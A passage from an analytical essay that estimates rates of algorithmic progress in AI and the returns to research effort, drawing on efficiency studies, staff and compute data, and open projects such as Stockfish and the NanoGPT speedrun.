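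Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the paper's result as 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. The small-scale figure matches Gundlach's most generous tally for small models, about 76× over the eleven years, which includes rough allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into units. They suggest the gain could be as low as 20× at 10^16 operations, less than the 32× that chips would have gained in ten years under Moore's Law.

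The 3,360× total depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 operations, so the curves extend roughly 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the difference between the exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves still passing through the measured results at 10^16 operations, the total would lie between 485× and 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage, because thousands of researchers have tuned transformers and few have tried to train LSTMs at large scale. The re-run by Melis and colleagues showed how much tuning can matter. Gundlach's team tuned both designs' learning rates with the same procedure, but they acknowledge that wider searches might narrow the gap.

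Because efficiency gains can vary with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the method. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so measured progress is zero. An old reference model can therefore make an increase in compute look like algorithmic progress.

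### Comparing models of equal capability

Loss on ordinary text is a narrow measure of what a model can do, so other researchers use benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's capability score to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

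The parameter k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families separates k from b, because the models in each family share a training recipe but use different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

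A different k would change this figure a lot. The LLaMA 2 family implies 4× a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family 20×, with confidence intervals running from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate does agree with other data. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5× a year, which would add 0.27 units at the average k. If better methods added about 0.3 more, the two together would account for roughly all of the rise.

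In his 2026 essay, Ho raises his best guess to about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his 10× guess might change from day to day. Comparing two models trained with about the same compute gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, which implies 2× to 5× a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen models at equal compute and gets between 1× and 10×.

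### Falling prices and catching up

The price of a fixed capability is easier to observe than training compute, which companies often keep secret. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Cottier and colleagues finding that this price has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers accept lower margins. Another study led by Gundlach reduced both effects by looking only at open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was 3.2× a year for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

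That figure measures the cost of using a model, which a developer can reduce by spending more on training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that ten to a hundred times as much training compute can cut the cost of running a model at the same quality to about a tenth. Some of the 3.2× may therefore come from larger training budgets.

The highest estimates come from models that match what others have already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. Along the median line, the compute required fell 16× a year.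 The weighted average was about 60×, with weights the author chose by judgment. The author expects only about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

The average depends on a few very steep lines, including one that implies 30,000× a year. The same analysis was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. A commenter there found 16× to 26× reasonable for more typical levels, but argued that even this was probably too high because developers may train later models specifically to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and more of the later models have reasoning training. The commenter also thought 3× was too low for catch-up.

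Developers who are catching up can use distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute. Compute estimates usually leave out the larger model's training, so DistilBERT appears to be a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Developers at the frontier can't get the same gain because they have no stronger model to copy.

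### Why the estimates disagree

The table lists the main estimates. The third column shows whether the procedure gives credit for better training data and for post-training.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Data and post-training | Distilled models | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's ImageNet score | Neither | Not a major factor | 1.7× |
| Epoch AI's regression, 2012–2023 | Loss on text | Data only in part | Not a major factor | 2.7× |
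| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on text | Rough allowance for data at small scale | Excluded | 1.5× (small scale), 2.1× (large scale) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | Both, in part | Excluded | 6× |
| Gundlach's price study | GPQA Diamond score | Both | Included | 3.2× |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Combined benchmark score | Both | Included | 16× to 60× |

Estimates based on benchmark scores are mostly higher than those based on loss. Better data is one likely reason. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Llama 2, from 2023, probably predicts obscure forum posts from 2008, spam and badly formatted web pages better than the newer Qwen3 does. Developers have stopped training on much of that text because nobody needs a model that can imitate it. The change improves scores in mathematics and programming but may worsen the loss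 on raw web text. Millidge estimates that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earn around a billion dollars a year, mostly from large AI developers.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from data. Gundlach's team reports that most older web datasets are within about 3× of one another in training efficiency, although a 10× improvement has been claimed for one newer dataset. Ho argues that gains from data and from scale both matter, but doubts that together they fully explain a rate of 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though their designs aren't that different.

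*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) takes this doubt further. Its author, who describes himself as far from an expert, argues that it is a coincidence that three well-known estimates agree on halving times of six to eight months. One of the three measures the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because of distillation. He thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He separates these improvements from better data, techniques that let models read longer texts, and engineering that makes better use of particular chips, which can only help until the chips are fully used.

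He checks this account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests the 600-fold fall might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from engineering. The last three multiply to 100×, or 1.9× a year. The learning methods alone would account for 1.3× a year. He chose these factors as guesses to fit the total, so they show only that a low rate is possible. His estimate of under 10× is also uncertain. An earlier version of the essay put it at 3× to 5×, and he raised it after readers listed improvements he had missed.

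His argument also leaves open what should count as algorithmic progress. A program that filters web pages well lets every later model train on better text for the same compute, which fits the usual definition. If a company pays specialists to write thousands of worked solutions, the gain depends on a large expense that someone must repeat for each new skill. A larger research community might speed up the first kind of improvement without affecting the second.

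### Did the rate rise as the field grew?

Estimates of algorithmic progress rise from 1.7× a year in the 2010s to 6× or more in the 2020s, but what they measure also changed. The early figure is for image recognition at a fixed score, while the later ones are for language models on a mix of benchmarks and include gains from data and post-training. Two studies of ImageNet gave 1.7× and 2.5× a year, so a change of method can produce a large difference without any change in the field.

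The regression can't show whether algorithmic progress sped up because it assumes a constant rate. Its confidence interval also includes both 2× and 6× a year, so the rate could have risen from one to the other within it.

The critical essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in 2025 that his team's 2020 estimate was 1.68× a year, that the pace had "probably sped up significantly since," and that it was now perhaps 4×. He can see results that outsiders can't, but the essay's author suspects that some of the gains are counted twice. When a company buys more chips, for example, they may sit idle more often because they are harder to coordinate. If its engineers fix the problem, they may record a 1.5× improvement in methods, while an outsider would see the same efficiency as before on more chips.

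The best public evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up is the faster growth of the capability index since April 2024. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the index grew 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards. If training compute grew 4.5× a year throughout, it would have added about 0.25 units a year at the average k. That leaves 0.10 units a year for better methods before April 2024 and 0.44 afterwards, equivalent to efficiency gains of about 1.8× and 13× a year. Using the k from LLaMA 2 gives 1.3× and 7×, and the k from LLaMA 3.1 gives 4× and about 70×. The size of the increase is therefore very uncertain, but the estimate rises in each case.

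This calculation is uncertain for several reasons. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are unreliable, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and the amount used for post-training is mostly unknown. If developers used more compute for post-training than anyone counted, the calculation would wrongly attribute the resulting gains to better methods. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which training figures exclude. The test for acceleration also often produces false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

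Even a real jump in 2024 would be weak evidence that a larger community speeds up progress, because the community was already growing rapidly before then. From 2012 to 2023, the number of papers and authors rose many times over, but there is no good evidence that efficiency improved faster at the end of that period than at the beginning.

Gundlach's results also suggest that the measured rate of progress partly reflects spending. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1× a year. If the transformer's advantage widens with compute, efficiency would have kept improving after 2017 even without new discoveries. The four post-2017 components that his team reverted improved efficiency by only 1.33× combined, while submissions to ICLR rose about fifteenfold between 2017 and 2024. This comparison understates researchers' contributions because it leaves out data, mixture-of-experts models,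 post-training and everything that made training more stable without saving operations. But it shows that measured progress can stay steady while the rate of discovery falls.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading, that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected more compute, and would have looked for different ones if compute budgets had stayed flat. The number of researchers would then matter more than Gundlach's breakdown implies, since somebody had to find ideas that could make use of the new chips. Past records can't separate the two readings, because budgets never stopped growing.

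The scale results are discouraging for academics and volunteers with few chips. The gains available at their scale have been smaller, and an idea that helps only large models looks worthless in the experiments they can run. Catch-up progress has favored them more. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 16× a year, a group with 1% of a company's budget could match that model in about 20 months. In the terms of the first section, this helps groups that were behind reach a higher level sooner, but it speeds up the frontier only if those groups then discover something that the leaders use.

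A direct test would rebuild the best training recipe of each year since 2012, tune them equally, and train each on the same data at several scales. Gundlach's team ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. Extending these experiments to about 10^22 operations, the 2023 trend for notable models, would take roughly 100,000 times as much compute as their largest LSTM run. Leading models have used more than 10^22 operations. The team considers it infeasible to tune much larger models thoroughly.

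## Statistical estimates of what extra research effort adds

Efficiency measurements show how fast methods improve. To estimate r, researchers also need to measure the effort behind the improvement and separate its effect from that of everything else that grew in the same years. Since 2020, several groups have tried this for machine learning, using benchmark scores, efficiency trends and company spending.

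### Authors and benchmark records

Tamay Besiroglu made one of the earliest attempts to estimate what extra research effort adds in a 2020 master's thesis. He collected results on 93 benchmarks in computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule). He measured research effort by the number of people who published on each subject in arXiv or Web of Science, a database of scholarly papers. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter on the economics of innovation, reports that effort in computer vision rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress. The other two subjects showed the same pattern.

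In Besiroglu's fitted model, crowding is strong and spillovers only partly offset it. He estimates that research productivity falls by 4% to 26%, presumably per year. For comparison, if the number of authors rose tenfold over a decade and progress got no faster, progress per author would fall by 90%, or about 21% a year.

The author count probably exaggerates the growth in effort, and therefore the fall in productivity per author, because many newcomers contribute only a fraction of a paper. Omitting compute makes that fall look smaller than it was, because some of the gains in scores came from larger models.

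### Estimates from a single growth rate

Erdil and colleagues measured progress by efficiency instead of benchmark scores. For four kinds of software, they had only an average growth rate over a period of four to 21 years. That is too little data to estimate the three unknown parameters of the Jones equation directly. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and gives more weight to the values that make the observed growth likely.

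The estimates started from a deliberately vague range, with a 90% chance that r lay between 0.03 and 38, and the observed growth narrowed it considerably. Effort is the number of authors on papers that OpenAlex tags with the relevant topics. The table covers two areas of machine learning and two older kinds of software. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The simple ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, so the growth in authors can be calculated from the ratio and the efficiency trend.

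| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Yearly growth in authors | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

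Efficiency in computer vision doubles every nine months, so the 90% interval means that doubling the number of researchers would put the field between 7 and 22 months ahead. In linear programming, the lead could be from a year and a half to almost twenty years.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they take the data as given. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining Moore's Law with another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a program needs to learn a game, not how much compute it needs. Erdil's team used the simple ratio to set the time scale of the starting range, and they acknowledge that this choice matters a lot. The medians for the two machine learning fields are within 5% of the simple ratio, so the Bayesian method mainly adds a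 measure of uncertainty.

The choice of which authors to count matters even more. The computer vision estimate includes only those whose papers OpenAlex tags with both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Few people worked on that combination in 2012, and growth of 89% a year implies that the number of authors rose nearly 600-fold in a decade. If the relevant effort had risen only tenfold, as in Besiroglu's thesis, the simple ratio would be 4.0 instead of 1.45.

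A single growth rate also provides almost no information about crowding. The median λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, the opposite of crowding. But the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02, so it also includes severe crowding. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates from the wider economics literature, which found fairly strong crowding.

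In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson treat the computer vision result as evidence that r is probably above 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency would take less than twice as much work as the one before. They add that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggests an equal or higher r for language models. They acknowledge that the number of researchers may be the wrong measure of effort and that the average researcher's ability may have changed. Their argument also rests on a count of authors alone, which credits people with whatever the extra chips of those years contributed.

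A further problem for all of these estimates is that promising fields attract researchers. Economists usually address this with an instrument, something that changes the number of researchers but has no other effect on the rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess software but found none with enough data and a convincing case that it affected progress only through effort. Without one, they say, the estimates could be too high or too low.

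### Staff growth at frontier developers

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for the companies that build the leading models. They use the simple ratio, which gives the right answer if both growth rates have been steady for long enough. For efficiency, they use the 2024 regression's figure of threefold a year. They assume that effort has also grown threefold a year, which gives:

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

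The assumption about effort rests partly on Epoch AI's estimate that staff numbers grow two- to threefold a year. Whitfill and Wu (2025) found similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022–2024. If staff were the only input and doubled each year, r would be ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or 1.58.

Compute is an input too, so Cunningham's team calculates the growth of total effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds and grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, effort would grow 2.8-fold a year with staff doubling and 3.2-fold with staff tripling. The corresponding values of r are 1.07 and 0.95. Counting compute therefore makes r much less sensitive to the uncertainty about staff growth,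 if the spending shares are right.

The next table applies the simple division to other measures of effort from earlier sections, with three estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. The lowest is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for small models, and the highest is Ho's best guess for all improvements, including post-training.

| Measure of effort | Yearly growth | r at 1.5× progress a year | r at 3× | r at 10× |
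|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide | 3.3-fold | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Staff at frontier developers, high estimate | 3-fold | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Staff at frontier developers, low estimate | 2-fold | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Submissions to ICLR | 1.5-fold | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| AI papers on arXiv | 1.33-fold | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Computer science authors on arXiv | 1.19-fold | 2.4 | 6.4 | 13.5 |

The results range from 0.3 to 13.5. The highest values cannot be realistic returns to adding authors. An r of 6.4 would mean that doubling the number of arXiv authors eventually makes methods 84 times as efficient. The estimate is this high because the calculation attributes to authors all the progress that came from companies' staff and chips over the same years.

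The results for company staff look more reasonable, but they combine data from different periods. The threefold rate of progress is an average for 2012–2023, while the staff figures start in 2022. Headcounts also include people who do no research. If a company triples its staff while the researchers' share falls from 60% to 45%, the number of researchers grows only 2.25-fold, and r rises from 1 to 1.35. Some new employees also came from universities or other AI companies, and hiring them increases one company's effort without increasing the field's total.

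The division is also unreliable when a field isn't growing steadily. Erdil and colleagues tested it on the chess program Stockfish, where they had enough data to fit the full equation. Efficiency grew 55% a year and effort 23%, so the division gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. If a field's effort stops growing while its efficiency keeps improving at a slowing pace, the division gives an infinite r.

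In AI, this estimate of r could be too low or too high. Staff growth at frontier developers probably accelerated after ChatGPT, and progress may not yet have caught up. If so, dividing the current rate of progress by the current rate of staff growth would underestimate r. Using a figure for progress that includes one-time gains, such as the switch to reasoning models, would overestimate it.

None of these studies divides effort between companies and the open community, though the split greatly affects the estimated benefit of adding outside researchers. As a rough calculation, suppose that researchers are the only input, company staff and efficiency each triple every year, and the number of outside researchers grows 19% a year. If outsiders account for a tenth of effective effort, r is 1.09 and doubling their number puts the field less than a month ahead. If they account for half, r is 1.73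 and the lead is six and a half months. The correct share cannot be determined from the growth rates alone.

### How much of the effort is compute

The effect of adding researchers also depends on how much they could accomplish without more chips. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates the contributions of people and compute in two computer vision tasks, using the compute cost and performance of 151 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021.

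The researchers trained a neural network on authors' publication records from 1993 onward to estimate each team's human capital, meaning its members' combined knowledge and skill, rather than just counting authors. These estimates explained 60% to 80% of the variation in important publication outcomes, compared with less than 20% for standard linear models. The researchers then fitted an equation relating an AI model's performance to its team's human capital and compute.

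They concluded that a firm doing deep learning research would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. American universities spend about 6% of their research budgets in those fields on equipment and software. In Besiroglu's model, the difference has a large long-run effect because investors can keep adding chips, while the number of scientists can grow only as fast as the population. The formula for the long-run growth rate of ideas is:

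growth of ideas = (a + b) ÷ (β − a) × population growth

Here a is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capital rises by 1%, b is the same for scientists, and β is the difficulty parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues use b = 0.4 and β = 0.5 as an illustration. With these values, ideas grow 0.90 times as fast as the population if capital's share of spending is 6%. If the share is 30%, they grow 1.74 times as fast as the population, almost double the rate at 6%. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate that spreading deep learning throughout US research would make productivity grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

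Their equation may overstate compute's role in discovery, because its output is a model's score, which also rises with the model's size. They cite an earlier result that compute explained 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. Strong teams may also get more compute, which makes it hard to separate the team's effect from that of compute.

Douglas and Verstyuk use a simpler production function for the whole field:

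output = A × compute^0.20 × workers^0.80

Workers are again people in US computing occupations, and compute is the total capacity of the computers that Americans have bought, after depreciation. The exponents are based on spending shares rather than AI data. In economic theory, a well-run organization's spending on an input reflects how much that input contributes, because managers would otherwise shift money to a more useful one. Payroll accounts for about 80% of the value that US research organizations add, so the workers' exponent is set to 0.80. The same method would give 0.55 for the US economy as a whole.

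They adjusted only A, which sets the overall scale. Compute doubles about every two years, and with an exponent of 0.20 that doubles output every ten years, which matches the growth of papers and patents. The equation explains 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and 73% in their benchmark index. High percentages are expected when every series grows roughly exponentially, so they are weak evidence for the exponents. In the last decade, the number of papers and patents has also mostly been lower than the equation predicts.

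Douglas and Verstyuk report that the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when funding fell and research stalled, do not stand out from the long-run trend. If output held up when funding fell, the number of people working on AI might matter less than expected. But their pre-2000 data have only one point per decade, so a short slump might not show up. Their measures of workers and compute also cover the whole computing industry, which kept growing during the AI winters.

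This table uses the same kind of production function to show how the compute share changes the effect of doubling the number of researchers without adding chips. It assumes r = 1 and threefold yearly progress.

| Source of the compute share | Compute share | Total effort after doubling researchers | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US university research, including all equipment and software | 6% | 1.92 times | 7.1 months |
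| Douglas and Verstyuk | 20% | 1.74 times | 6.1 months |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, as five times the university share | 30% | 1.62 times | 5.3 months |
| Frontier models, by share of development cost | 67% | 1.26 times | 2.5 months |

The cost share for frontier models is probably the most relevant because it comes from the companies this estimate is about. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if companies divide their budgets imperfectly, these shares still reflect how much managers think each input is worth. A chip shortage would also distort the shares, since companies might want more compute than they can buy.

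### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

The table assumes that the elasticity of substitution between people and compute is 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, using staff and compute figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher if chips can easily replace people, but should have kept the ratio the same if the two work only in fixed proportions.

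Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of this test. When they counted all research compute, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which makes people and compute good substitutes. When they measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the leading models, the estimate was close to zero, which makes them strong complements. In the setup of the earlier table, with equal weights and the chess value of r, ten times as many researchers would put the field about 14 months ahead if the elasticity is 2.6 and would add nothing if it is zero.

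To see why the two versions give different results, suppose a company doubles its researchers while its research compute and the size of its largest training run both grow fivefold. Compute per researcher rises 2.5-fold, so compute seems more plentiful. But the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before, so each researcher gets half as many.

Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. This probably varies by type of idea, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, while the gain from later components stays about the same. Forethought argues that better algorithms would ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. That would help if experiments stayed at a fixed level of capability, but companies have so far used more efficient methods to train more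 capable models, and their largest training runs have kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues regard Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive because they rest on only four companies and about a decade of data.

### AI systems as research effort

AI systems that write code and run experiments also add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much they would have to add for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. One point on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to roughly 15% more effective training compute, so with an r of 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's own staff reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so a fourfold gain is 9% a point.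 Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by the research organization METR found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2% to 4% a point. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. The 15% threshold would fall below 9% if r were above about 1.8.

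## Open projects with full records: Stockfish, the NanoGPT speedrun and Parameter Golf

Lines of code, headcounts and payrolls are indirect measures of research effort, and most estimates of r depend on something like them. A few open projects allow closer measurement. In each, a community works toward one numerical target, such as winning more chess games or training a small model in less time. The organizers fix the computing conditions, so nobody can improve a score by buying more chips. Anyone can read the log of accepted changes, which includes dates and names and gives some indication of how much work went into the changes. AI companies presumably keep similar records of their research, but they don't publish them.

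### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers improve in public. Anyone can propose a patch, usually a small change to the code. A system called Fishtest then plays the patched version against the current one on computers that volunteers lend. It starts with fast games, then plays slower ones, and stops when a statistical test shows whether the patch helps.

A chess player who is 100 Elo points stronger than an opponent scores about 64% against them. A Stockfish patch that adds 2 points raises the expected score against the old version from 50% to only 50.3%, so detecting the difference takes tens of thousands of games. Few papers that claim a benchmark record test their results this thoroughly.

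To convert Elo into a compute-equivalent gain, researchers need to know how much stronger the program gets with more thinking time. If doubling the thinking time adds 70 points, a patch that adds 7 points is worth a tenth of a doubling, or about 7% more compute (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). In practice, each further doubling adds fewer points, so Epoch AI used a measured curve instead of a constant. It measured effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day.

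From these data, Epoch AI estimated an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 1.12. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year, so permanently doubling the number of tests would eventually put the program about 16 months ahead of where it would otherwise be, with a range of 10 to 21 months across the interval. Epoch AI gives this estimate of r more weight than its estimates for computer vision and other software, for which it had much less data.

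Counting tests is useful because it includes the ideas that failed. But the number of tests can double because more people join, because volunteers lend more computers, or because one developer submits many small variations. The estimate therefore predicts how much Stockfish would gain from doubling both the attempts and the computers that run them, but not how much it would gain from twice as many developers sharing the same computers.

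The count also leaves out work done elsewhere. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues consider statistical models that allow for such jumps. Programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had used this kind of network first. Fishtest recorded the tests of the network but not the work of inventing it, so part of the gain attributed to Stockfish's testers came from outside the project.

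### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It grew out of a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. In May 2024, the program needed 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) turned this result into a challenge to reach the same loss faster on the same number of chips.

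Contestants may change almost anything, including the model's design and the optimizer, but not the training or test text. Results vary from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. This blocks most of the lucky records that inflate other benchmark series. Machines also differ slightly in speed, so contestants time the old and new programs on the same hardware, and the maintainer subtracts the time saved from the official record.

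| Date | Record time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and encoding of word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimizer, Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the network's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A new software library for the attention layers |
| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | A set of small changes by six people |
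| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many small changes since the previous row |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes (77.5 seconds) | Changes found by an automated research system |

In an April 2026 analysis, METR counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which together gave a 31-fold speedup. The 77.5-second record, from the company Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), brings the total speedup to about 35-fold.

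The record time at first fell 15-fold in less than eight months, but then only 2.3-fold in the following 17 months, or about 1.8-fold a year. Progress also came in bursts. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, according to the essay *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Many of the changes behind that fall had appeared only in the project's code repository, so a count of papers would have missed them.

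Training time isn't quite the same as compute, because a program can also save time by using the chips more fully. Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library, cut one record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes without changing the method. But in the first phase, most of the gain came from learning more from each piece of text. The three-minute program trained on 0.73 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about a fourteenth of the 10 billion that Karpathy's used.

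Over a longer period, the difference between time and compute matters more. Parker Whitfill estimates that the time to train GPT-2 on fixed hardware has fallen 707-fold since 2019 (the 700-fold figure in the first section). METR's analysis compares this with Gundlach's estimate that the cost has fallen about 75-fold. Both researchers estimate that FLOP efficiency has improved only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Much of the 707-fold gain therefore came from running more operations per second on the same chips, for example by storing numbers less precisely.

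### Where the speedrun's ideas came from

METR's analyst, with help from the AI system Claude Code, sorted every record by where its main idea came from. "Imported" ideas came directly from a paper or software library, "adapted" ideas needed significant changes, and "invented" ideas originated in the speedrun.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
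|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7-fold | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0-fold | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6-fold | 14% |

Only one of the first 20 NanoGPT speedrun records, the one that introduced Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of later records. The early contestants mostly adopted methods that other researchers had already published, and they began inventing more as those ran out.

Most of the gains also came from fairly simple changes. METR's analyst rated each idea by how obvious it was, and the shallow and moderate ones account for 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, which leaves about 1.5-fold for the deeper ideas. In November 2024, one contributor cut the time by 30% by moving to FlexAttention, a newly released part of PyTorch that took sophisticated engineering to build but little to use.

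These ratings are one analyst's judgment. The breakdown credits each idea only with the time it saved on the day of its record, so an early invention gets no credit for later changes it made possible. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem when they multiplied separate gains.

### How Muon reached large models

The optimizer Muon is the clearest case of an idea moving from the speedrun into large models. An optimizer starts from the gradient, which gives the adjustment to each weight that reduces the model's error fastest. For one layer of the network, the gradient is a grid of numbers that combines many directions of change, each with its own strength. A few directions usually dominate, so an ordinary training step barely moves along the others. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so its steps also move along the weaker directions.

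The exact way to do this is too slow to repeat at every training step. Muon instead puts each strength, x, through a short formula five times:

new x = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

If one direction starts with a strength of 1 and another with 0.1, Muon's formula brings both to about 0.7. It leaves strengths anywhere between roughly 0.68 and 1.13, and Jordan found that differences this small hardly matter. In the speedrun, the model learned about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon, which added less than 2% to the running time.

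METR's analyst counts Muon as an invention, but the speedrunners built it on published theory and on work from a contest with a different target. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested speeding up an older optimizer called Shampoo with the type of formula Muon uses, and Bernstein sent Jordan's group a draft of their paper. Jordan had worked out many of the practical details in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark.

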